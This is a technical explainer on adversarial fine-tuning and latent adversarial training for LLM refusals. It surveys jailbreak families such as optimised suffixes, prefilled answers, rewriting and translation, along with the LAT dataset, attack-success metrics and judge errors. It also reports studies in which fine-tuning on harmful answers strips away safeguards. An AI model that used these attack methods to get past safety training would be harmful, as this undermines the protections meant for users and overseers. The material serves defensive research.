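# Adversarial Supervised Fine-Tuning and Latent Adversarial Training: What They Change in a Language Model and How Robustness Is Measured

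## Refusals, jailbreaks and adversarial training

Adversarial supervised fine-tuning and latent adversarial training are two methods for making a language model refuse harmful requests more reliably. Both usually start from a model that already refuses most plainly worded harmful requests but often complies with disguised ones. Adversarial supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on harmful requests written to provoke failures, each paired with a safe answer to imitate. Latent adversarial training also teaches the model to give the safe answer, but while an optimisation procedure alters its internal activations to make it as likely as possible to fail. People confuse the two methods partly because the same public dataset, which was released with the best-known paper on latent adversarial training, is used for both.

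### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these single steps, a decomposition that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, take as their starting point. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$,

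$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To produce an answer, software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random, in which case a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. Each token conditions all the later ones. An answer that has opened with an apology will probably go on to refuse, and one that has opened by agreeing will probably go on to help.

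Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token; this vector is the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Both add their output to it:

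$$h^{(l)}=h^{(l-1)}+\text{attention output}+\text{feed-forward output}.$$

Here $h^{(l)}$, the vector at one position after layer $l$, is a running sum called the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues take this description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), and *Tracr* (2023) compares the stream to a memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into one score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each $e^{z_v}$ by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens.

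Softmax never returns exactly zero. A model that refuses a request therefore still gives some probability, perhaps a minute one, to every compliant answer.

### How a model comes to refuse

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For each pair it lowers the loss

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

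by moving every parameter a little in the direction that makes the given tokens more probable. Since probabilities sum to one, other answers lose ground, but the training does not single out any of them. If the given answer is a refusal, the harmful answer becomes less likely only as a side effect. Some forms of refusal training add a second term that pushes the probability of a specified harmful answer down.

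Developers usually combine fine-tuning on safety data with methods that learn from people's preferences between answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a benchmark of harmful requests and automated attacks, describes the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Zephyr 7B, whose developers tuned it for helpfulness and did not train it to avoid harmful outputs, complied with 83% of the benchmark's standard requests when they were worded plainly. Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of the same size that went through several rounds of manual attacks and fixes, complied with none. The gap suggests that safety training matters a great deal, but the models also differ in other ways that may contribute to it.

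A refusal of this kind makes a harmful answer less likely but doesn't rule it out, so one refusal is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing when sampled repeatedly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. In their main test, none of three automatic judges counted any successes. They then drew 100 answers to each request at temperature 0.8, the default of a common tool for running models. The judge that assessed content, another language model with written scoring instructions, found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. That figure may be too high, because some of the outputs were incoherent or off-topic, and scoring 100 answers per request gives a judge 100 chances to raise a false alarm.

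Fine-tuning also supervises only a model's behaviour and does not directly shape its inner knowledge or representations, so capabilities that the model rarely uses can resurface, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content which it would otherwise refuse to produce. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's problem as a search:

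$$\text{find } P \ \text{ such that } \ \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\,G)=\text{True}.$$

$G$ is the harmful goal, $P$ is a prompt of any length, $\mathrm{LLM}(P)$ is the model's answer to $P$, and $\mathrm{JUDGE}$ is a person or program that decides whether the answer serves the goal. The definition does not require $P$ to look like $G$, which explains why so many different attacks exist. An attack family is a group of attacks that produce prompts in the same way.

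| Attack family | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Whether the model refuses the harmful request in plain words |
| Prefilled answer | Whether the model can return to refusing after the attacker has written the opening of its reply |
| Optimised suffix (GCG, AutoPrompt) | Whether a string of tokens, found by a search that uses the model's gradients, tips it into complying |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR, TAP) | Whether refusal survives fluent rewordings that an attacking model revises in the light of earlier replies |
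| Many-shot | Whether a long run of examples of compliance ahead of the request outweighs refusal training |
| Best-of-N resampling | Whether refusal holds over many attempts, typically with small random changes to the prompt |
| Translation | Whether refusal carries over to other languages, especially those with little training text |
| Code-style encoding | Whether the model still recognises a harmful request in the form of code or a cipher |
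| Multi-turn conversation | Whether refusal holds when the harmful aim emerges gradually over several exchanges |
| Inpainting | Whether refusal holds for prompts that a second model wrote backwards from a harmful answer |

The direct request serves as a baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for instance, compares a model's behaviour with and without an attack. The attack families also differ in the access they require. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) needs the model's parameters, while PAIR and TAP need only its replies.

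Inpainting, the newest method in the table, starts with a harmful answer and fills in prompts that might have preceded it. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from an answer because it learns prompts and answers jointly, whereas an ordinary language model goes from prompt to answer. The resulting prompts can be natural text, without the gibberish typical of optimised suffixes.

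### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an attack, and of a defence, is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains an answer judged harmful. With $n$ requests and up to $K$ attempts at each, Nguyen and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i,y_{it})=1 \text{ for at least one attempt } t\le K\big].$$

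Here $q_i$ is the $i$-th request and $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on attempt $t$. The judge $J$ returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. Mazeika and colleagues instead measure the share of test prompts that succeed when the model gives one answer to each, using greedy decoding.

The chance that an attack succeeds at least once depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p=0.01$, this is 1% after one attempt and about 60% after 90 attempts with the same attack.

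The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of cases across three models as successful attacks, while a judge that assessed the content of the answers counted 2.7%. Of the 50 answers they inspected from one of these models, Vicuna 7B, 31 only translated the request back into English. Chao and colleagues had already compared judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 prompts and answers. Phrase matching agreed with the experts in 56.0% of cases, and the language model Llama 3 70B agreed in 90.7%. An attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the judge and the number of attempts.

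### Training as a game against an adversary

Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. The remedy has two steps. First an adversary, holding the model fixed, looks for the change to the input that hurts the model most. Then the model trains on the changed input with the right answer attached. The steps alternate, so each new attack aims at the model as it now stands. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its standard form:

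$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

In this formula, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its right answer, and $\delta$ is the perturbation that the adversary adds to $x$. The adversary chooses $\delta$ from the set $\mathcal{S}$, which typically contains all perturbations whose size stays below a bound $\epsilon$. The loss $L$ is large when the model does badly on $y$, so the inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation that makes the loss largest. $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ averages this largest loss over pairs from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make that average as small as possible.

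For images, the inner step is straightforward. The adversary computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moves back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if it has overstepped the bound, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues stress that a small inner maximum guarantees that no permitted perturbation can fool the model. However, the guarantee covers only perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$, and in practice the adversary may miss the true maximum. Even within the bound, their best network for CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

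Plain fine-tuning on a collection of old attacks has no inner maximum. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from adversarial training because a fixed dataset of attack prompts does not adapt to the model during training. By that criterion, adversarial supervised fine-tuning is not adversarial training, despite its name.

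Applying the formula to language models also changes what $\mathcal{S}$ should contain. A small $\epsilon$ makes sense for images because a photograph of a cat with a little noise is still a photograph of a cat. But a jailbreak may share no words with the plain request. Hu and colleagues therefore define robustness for language models by the output, so a robust model should avoid harmful content whatever the prompt. No small neighbourhood around a training prompt covers every prompt that could elicit such content, and any $\mathcal{S}$ that a developer can feasibly search is a fraction of what an attacker can type.

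### Why the adversary's move is costly in text

Tokens are discrete, so an adversary can't change text by tiny amounts as it can an image. Casper and colleagues also note that gradients cannot pass through the step that splits text into tokens. The adversary therefore has to search among combinations of tokens. A suffix of 20 tokens has about $10^{90}$ candidates with a vocabulary of 32,000, the size that Llama 2 uses. GCG uses gradients with respect to the token vectors to pick promising substitutions and then tests them, which makes the search feasible but slow. Mazeika and colleagues put the time for one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model at 20 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

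At that rate, attacking eight fresh prompts at each of 500 training steps would take more than 1,300 processor-hours. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this with R2D2, a training method that keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and, at each step, improves eight of them with five more GCG steps instead of starting over. Training took 16 hours on eight processors. Across all the benchmark's text requests, GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for Zephyr 7B, its closest counterpart without the defence. The success rate of AutoPrompt, a related suffix attack that was not used in training, fell from 60.5% to 5.5%. The defence did much less against a different family of attacks, which rewrite the prompt. PAIR fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, and TAP from 66.5% to 60.8%.

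The inner step takes much less computation when it perturbs continuous vectors instead of tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues perturb the token embeddings, where gradients apply directly. Ten gradient steps are enough for an attack, and for most of their models they set $\epsilon$ between 5% and 10% of the average size of a token embedding. They calculate that R2D2 uses about 128 times as much computation on a single adversarial example and 299 times as much on training as a whole. However, the perturbed vectors generally don't correspond to any text that someone could enter, so separate tests with real prompts are needed to check whether the robustness carries over. Latent adversarial training adds the perturbation to hidden activations deeper in the network, and it also relies on robustness carrying over to real prompts.

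## The training data and what fine-tuning on it does

The best-known form of latent adversarial training needs two answers to every harmful request, a safe one for the model to learn and a harmful one for the adversary to push the model toward. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of these triples, each a request with its two answers, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The public version is known as the LAT dataset.

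### Where the triples come from

A different language model wrote each part of the triple. For the requests, Sheshadri and colleagues started from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests released with the GCG attack. They showed Mistral 7B some examples and had it write more, adapting Self-Instruct, a method in which a model expands a small set of seed examples into a large one. They kept requests of intermediate length. To avoid near-duplicates, they used BERT, an older language model, to turn each request into a vector, grouped similar vectors and kept one request from each group.

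The harmful answers come from Zephyr 7B, the model tuned for helpfulness that complied with most of HarmBench's plainly worded requests. The safe answers come from Llama 2 7B Chat, which was explicitly told to refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned two models on this data, so they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on its own refusals and Llama 3 8B on those of its predecessor.

Kumar (2024), in *Overriding Safety Protections of Open-Source Models*, describes the public version of the dataset as 4,950 rows with three columns: "prompt", "chosen" for the safe answer and "rejected" for the harmful one. In the two rows Kumar prints, the request is blunt, and the safe answer apologizes, then explains why that particular request is a bad idea. The harmful answers begin by agreeing, and one, on malware, first recommends a common programming language and a program that only displays a message. If these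 rows are typical, the harmful column shows more about how a compliant answer begins than about what an expert could do with the request.

### Three senses of "adversarial"

People call training data adversarial for at least three reasons, and only some of them apply here.

A prompt can be adversarial because it asks for something harmful. Every request in the LAT dataset is meant to do so.

Training data can also be adversarial because someone produced it to make models fail. The LAT requests fit this description loosely, since Mistral 7B wrote them in imitation of AdvBench, a dataset made for attacking models. However, Sheshadri and colleagues selected the requests for length and variety, not for whether any model had failed on them.

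In the strictest sense, training is adversarial only if an optimiser works against the current model. The training examples would then change if the developer swapped in another model, as they would with R2D2 or latent adversarial training. The rows of the LAT dataset, however, are the same for Llama and Qwen and do not change during training.

Plain fine-tuning on the LAT dataset is adversarial only in its subject matter and purpose, so a developer who reports training on "LAT data" may not have done any latent adversarial training.

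### Toward and away losses

With a safe and a harmful answer to each request, training can raise the probability of one and lower the probability of the other. Sheshadri and colleagues do both in their refusal training, following Mazeika and colleagues. For a prompt $x$, a safe answer $c$ and a harmful answer $r$, the two losses, written token by token, are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\sum_{t}\ln p_\theta(c_t\mid x,\,c_{<t}),\qquad
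\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\sum_{t}\ln\big(1-p_\theta(r_t\mid x,\,r_{<t})\big).$$

Here $c_t$ is the $t$-th token of the safe answer, $c_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $r_t$ and $r_{<t}$ are the same for the harmful answer. The toward loss is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the refusal. The away loss is large when the model assigns a high probability to the next token of the harmful answer, and close to zero when it assigns a low one.

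The away loss needs to be computed on each token separately. In the formula for their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues write it with the probability of the whole harmful answer. Taken literally, that version would have almost no effect. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$, so $1-p$ is practically 1 and the loss is practically zero before training begins. For their related experiments on removing knowledge from models, they write the loss as a sum over tokens, which provides a useful training signal.

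Suppose the model gives the next token of the harmful answer a probability of 0.9. The away loss for this token is $-\ln(1-0.9)=2.30$. If training lowers the probability to 0.1, the loss falls to $-\ln(0.9)=0.105$. The loss can't go below zero, so further training can reduce it only slightly.

A developer could instead minimise $\ln p$, which amounts to running supervised fine-tuning in reverse. This loss is $-0.105$ at $p=0.9$ and $-2.30$ at $p=0.1$, and it goes on falling without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The practical consequence shows up in how hard each loss pushes on the token's score $z$, the number that softmax turns into a probability. Because $dp/dz=p(1-p)$,

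$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[-\ln(1-p)\big]=p,\qquad \frac{d}{dz}\big[\ln p\big]=1-p.$$

| Probability of the harmful token | Loss $-\ln(1-p)$ | Downward push on its score | Loss $\ln p$ | Downward push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.999 |

With $-\ln(1-p)$, the push against a harmful token is strongest while the token is likely and fades as it becomes unlikely. With $\ln p$, a token with a probability of one in a thousand still receives almost the full push, while one that is nearly certain receives very little. Since training minimises the sum of all the losses, driving harmful tokens from one in a thousand to one in a billion can offset a higher loss on safe answers or ordinary conversation, though it hardly improves safety. A threshold on the $\ln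 p$ term prevents this. With a floor of −5, for instance, the term stops contributing once $p$ is below about 0.7%, and training then reduces only the other terms.

A model can satisfy even a well-behaved away loss by refusing everything. To prevent this, Sheshadri and colleagues add a third term, computed on UltraChat, a dataset of harmless conversations. For Llama 2, this term is plain supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat's answers. For Llama 3, it penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved. They found that the divergence penalty generally gave better results, and suggest that it may preserve more of a model's abilities when the harmless dataset is of lower quality than the model itself.

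The toward loss only shows the model a refusal in progress. From the second token of a harmful answer onward, the away loss trains the model to make the next harmful token less likely when part of the answer is already written. An attacker creates the same situation by writing the opening of the model's reply. The away loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so it doesn't directly train the model to return to a refusal.

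### Refusal training on Llama 3

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with these losses and no perturbations, as a baseline for their own method. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the resulting models with six attacks. They used StrongREJECT's judge, which is based on GPT-4o, to determine whether an attack had succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | After refusal training |
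|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8% | 13.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% |
| Many-shot combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% |

These are large gains for a method without an adversary. The training data contained no optimised suffixes, yet GCG's success rate fell by four-fifths. Fine-tuning did little harm on the measures that Sheshadri and colleagues used. The model still complied with all of their harmless requests, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was virtually unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same triples therefore accounts for much of the improvement that latent adversarial training shows over the original model.

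The exception is PAIR, whose success rate rose by more than half and fell to 3.3% only when Sheshadri and colleagues added perturbations of the embeddings and hidden activations. This may be because the other five attacks keep the harmful request in plain words and add something before or after it, whereas PAIR rewrites the request. If so, training on blunt requests would help most against attacks that keep the blunt wording. The table is consistent with this explanation, but one exception among six attacks is weak evidence for it.

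The size of the PAIR result is also uncertain. The standard error of 1.0 percentage point covers variation between training runs but not errors by the judge. Sheshadri and colleagues inspected answers by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" may have been false positives, which matters a lot when the rates are only 8.9% and 14.3%. When they used HarmBench's judge instead, PAIR's success rate against the original model was 54.0%. They report that comparisons between training methods look similar under both judges, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

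Sheshadri and colleagues list three refusal-trained versions of Llama 3 8B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, alongside three that they trained with latent perturbations, so other researchers can check such comparisons themselves.

### Training on one column

The away loss is optional, and users of the LAT dataset have also trained on only one column. Kumar fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the chosen answers and another on the rejected ones. Each run lasted only 50 steps and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Kumar then gave the original model and both fine-tuned copies 320 test requests from HarmBench and used Llama Guard 3, which classifies unsafe content, to judge the answers.

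Llama Guard marked 131 of the original model's 320 answers as unsafe (40.9%). It marked 22 as unsafe after training on the chosen column (6.9%) and 301 after training on the rejected column (94.1%). Kumar prints 59.06% for the original model, which is the share of answers in the column for safe ones, and 7.38% for the model trained on the chosen column, which is 22 divided by its 298 safe answers. The advertised rise of 35% and fall of 51.68% are calculated from these printed percentages, but the counts imply a rise of 53 percentage points and a fall of 34. Kumar may have swapped the original model's two counts, in which case its unsafe rate really was 59%. Either way, training on the rejected column raised the rate and training on the chosen column lowered it.

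Kumar's test used no jailbreaks. The safe model learned to refuse blunt requests from a few thousand examples, and the test doesn't show how it would handle disguised ones. The safety training also lowered accuracy on trivia questions that came with a false statement about the answer, from 49.2% for the original model to 44.4% for the safe one, although the two did about equally well on the questions alone. With the false statements included, the accuracy of the model trained on harmful answers fell to 29.1%.

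Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on each of six datasets to find out what in a dataset weakens a model's safeguards. One was the LAT dataset, from which they used 4,948 requests with only their harmful answers. They stopped each run at the same training loss to keep the amount of learning comparable. They then attacked the models with GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, which all use gradients to search for jailbreak prompts, allowing five attempts per attack.

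Training on the LAT dataset's harmful answers raised the average success rate of the three attacks from 18.8% to 42.5%. Training on Alpaca, a large set of harmless instructions, raised it only to 20.4%, and three specialised datasets on law, cybersecurity and electrical engineering raised it to between 20.0% and 21.7%. Pandey and colleagues saw a similar effect of the LAT data on two other models using PEZ alone, with the success rate rising from 23.0% to 41.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 21.3% to 38.8% for Falcon 7B.

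Fine-tuning on another harmful dataset, one that accompanied a defence called circuit breaking, did more damage and brought the average for Llama to 61.7%. Its samples are about 311 tokens long, compared with 111 for the LAT samples. Across the six datasets, attack success was higher for those with longer answers, but also for those with more toxic answers. Six datasets are too few to separate the effects of length and toxicity.

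The harm varied by topic. GCG's success rate rose from 0% to 50% on requests about crime but stayed at 8.3% on requests about drugs and chemical weapons. General benchmark scores barely changed, with MMLU falling by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only capability scores would have noticed almost nothing.

Together, the two studies show that training on the same rows of the LAT dataset can strengthen a model's refusals or remove them, depending on which column the model is trained to produce, so the dataset has no protective effect of its own.

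### The wording of the safe answer

Developers often fine-tune a model again after safety training, for example to improve it at a particular task. This can make the model refuse harmful requests less often, even if the new data is harmless. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that this happens partly because of how the refusals are worded. They found that Llama 3 8B Instruct began half of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot provide information". In their view, a stock phrase like this is easy to learn and easy to overwrite because it has little to do with the request and is very unlike what the model would otherwise write.

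To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, varying only the safe answers to the harmful ones. Some models learned refusals from a fixed list of sentences. Others learned refusals that an instruction-tuned model gave on its own. A third group learned explanations tailored to each request, which came from asking an instruction-tuned model to analyse why the request was harmful. When that model's tendency to refuse interfered with this analysis, they first weakened the tendency. They measured how often the trained models gave harmful answers to AdvBench requests, then trained them all on another 10,000 harmless instructions and measured again.

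| Model | Fixed refusals | An instruction-tuned model's refusals | Tailored explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |

Tailored explanations led to the lowest rate of harmful answers in every row, both before and after the second round. But the results only partly support the claim that they survive further training better. With tailored explanations, the harmful rate rose least on Llama, by 25.5 percentage points, but most on Qwen, by 29.9 points, where it stayed lowest because it had started so much lower. The more solid result is that fixed refusals ended up worst on all three models. No wording came close to preserving safety, since even the best model gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests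 after a round of harmless training.

The toward loss may partly explain the weakness of fixed refusals. It pushes up the score of each target token by $1-p$, so it changes the model most when the model was unlikely to write the target. Zhang and colleagues measured the gradients at the output layer of Llama 3 8B on four harmful prompts. A fixed refusal produced a gradient of size 58.6, close to the 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, while a tailored answer produced 7.3. The sample is small, and tailored answers are also longer and more varied, so the measurement doesn't isolate the cause.

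Zhang and colleagues did not use the LAT dataset, and their training had no away loss. Still, the dataset's chosen responses most resemble the refusals in the table's middle column, because Llama 2 7B Chat wrote them and, in Kumar's two examples, they combine a stock apology with a reason specific to the request. Rewriting the chosen responses as fuller explanations might therefore help, though at some risk. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with highly specific harmful detail, Llama 3 8B gave them to 5.2% of requests after training on tailored explanations, compared with 4.0% after fixed refusals and 3.3% after an instruction-tuned model's refusals.

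The advantage of tailored explanations did extend to a different kind of later training. Zhang and colleagues further trained two of the Llama models on school mathematics problems. Afterward, the model that had learned fixed refusals refused 16.2% of AdvBench requests, down from 60.6%, and the one that had learned tailored explanations refused 34.2%, down from 67.7%.

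## What counts as held out, and how robustness is scored

According to the same judge, refusal training on the LAT dataset made Llama 3 8B more resistant to five of six attacks but less resistant to the sixth, PAIR. A developer who tested only the first five would have seen only improvement. The meaning of a robustness result depends on how much the test attacks differ from the training data and how the evaluators decide that an attack has succeeded.

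### Four degrees of novelty

A test is held out if the developer used none of it to train the model or choose the training settings. A held-out test can be new in several ways. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse 1,000 harmful requests in plain English. One request asks for a phishing email from a fake bank, and none mentions electricity meters.

| What is new | Invented test |
|---|---|
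| Wording of a trained request | "Draft a message that tricks a bank's customers into giving away their passwords" |
| Harmful topic | "How can I make my electricity meter show less than I use?" |
| Attack family | The request about the meter, translated into Zulu |
| Attack adapted to the defence | A prompt that an attacker designs after studying how the developer trained the model |

The model might refuse the first two requests and answer the third. Its training examples fit the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in plain English" equally well. The first two requests are also in plain English, so they can't show which rule the model has learned.

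New topics are hard to guarantee because public datasets borrow from one another. Sheshadri and colleagues generated the LAT dataset from AdvBench examples, and Hu and colleagues tested a model trained on it with requests from JailbreakBench. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that JailbreakBench overlaps with AdvBench, so the model may have trained on some of the test topics. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, took some of their training requests from AdvBench and removed any that duplicated their HarmBench test requests, though the remaining requests could still share topics with the test set.

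Attacks with different names can also be similar. R2D2, which trains against GCG, produced a model that resisted AutoPrompt but remained vulnerable to PAIR. Beyer and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from what the attacks optimise. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its response with a fixed sentence from the dataset, nearly always of the form "Sure, here is...". They report that R2D2 protects fairly well against other attacks with this aim, whereas PAIR depends much less on the fixed sentence.

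This matters for latent adversarial training because the harmful answers it trains against also tend to begin by agreeing. Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request for a blog post about a software library and measured how likely each was to begin its answer with "Sure, here's a blog post". Models trained with latent perturbations, embedding perturbations or circuit breaking gave this opening an extremely low probability. An attack that aims for "Sure, here" may therefore fail against such a model even if a different opening would lead to the same harmful answer. The test used a single prompt, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that an attacker who knows the defence could do better by aiming for a different opening.

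Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that, in earlier research, attacks adapted to each defence defeated more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning venues. They doubt that outside researchers will test language-model defences as thoroughly, because the attacks require so much more computation and human effort. If they are right, the absence of a published break is weak evidence that a defence works.

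### How a judge decides

Mazeika and colleagues note that phrase matching, the simplest method, mainly detects refusals, so it counts even gibberish as a successful attack. Sheshadri and colleagues used it only to measure how often their models complied with harmless requests, where it is more suitable because the aim is to detect refusals.

The HarmBench classifier is a Llama 2 13B language model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned on GPT-4's judgments. It outputs yes or no for whether an answer carries out the harmful request. On their hand-labelled validation set, its outputs matched the human labels about as often as GPT-4's did.

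StrongREJECT asks for more detail. Its grader records whether the model refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is. The score is

$$s=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{convincing}+\text{specific}-2}{8},$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The score runs from 0 to 1, and every refusal gets 0. The grader's developers explain in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that they gave the two ratings equal weight because weights fitted to data depended heavily on which prompts and jailbreaks they used. They wanted the score to remain reasonable for jailbreaks they had not seen. The instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reprints, tell the grader to choose the higher rating when in doubt.

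Researchers use the name StrongREJECT for several different judges. Sheshadri and colleagues used a version based on GPT-4o, while Beyer and colleagues used a much smaller model, Gemma 2B, fine-tuned for the task. The version in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) replaces "convincing" with "correct" and assesses whether someone who followed the answer would succeed. A fluent but useless recipe could score highly on the original rubric but poorly on this one.

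Researchers also report the score in two ways. Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the score exceeds 0.5, so an answer with two ratings of 3, which scores exactly 0.5, doesn't count. Chen and colleagues report the average score, multiplied by 100. The two measures can differ widely. If two answers out of ten score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.2 and the success rate is 20%. If five score 0.4 and the rest score 0, the average is still 0.2, which Chen and colleagues would report as 20, but the success rate is zero.

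### When the judge is wrong

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that false positives may sometimes outnumber real successes, even though StrongREJECT's developers designed it to avoid such errors. This can happen when a model gives few harmful answers, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 3% of harmless ones. If an undefended model gives 500 harmful answers out of 1,000, the judge flags 450 of them and 15 harmless answers, so 3% of the flagged answers are harmless. If the model gives only 20 harmful answers out of 1,000 after safety training, the judge flags 18 of them and about 29 of the 980 harmless ones, so 62% of the flagged answers are harmless.

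In this example, the measured success rate falls from 46.5% to 4.7%, while the true rate falls from 50% to 2%, so the judge's errors make the defence look less effective than it is. They also make small differences between two strong defences hard to interpret, since one model may just word its harmless answers more suspiciously.

Repeated sampling makes the problem worse. If a judge wrongly marks one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, and the errors are independent, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts per request will produce at least one false success for about 63% of requests.

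In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila measured these errors on real attacks. They ran five attacks on four models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and had people rate 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, the raters considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages printed beside these counts, but it also reports that higher human ratings were rarer, which supports the counts. The raters' standard for harm was not especially strict, since they counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions would not work.

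The researchers then drew a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers and tested four other judges on it. On average, they did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

The "coin flip" in the title overstates how bad judges are in general. The study included only answers that one judge had already counted as successful attacks, so it left out easy cases such as outright refusals. It shows that judges are poor at separating real successes from false ones among such answers. That is still a serious weakness, because these answers determine the attack success rate. In one comparison, best-of-N went from the strongest attack to the weakest when the researchers multiplied each attack's success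 rate by the share of its counted successes that were real.

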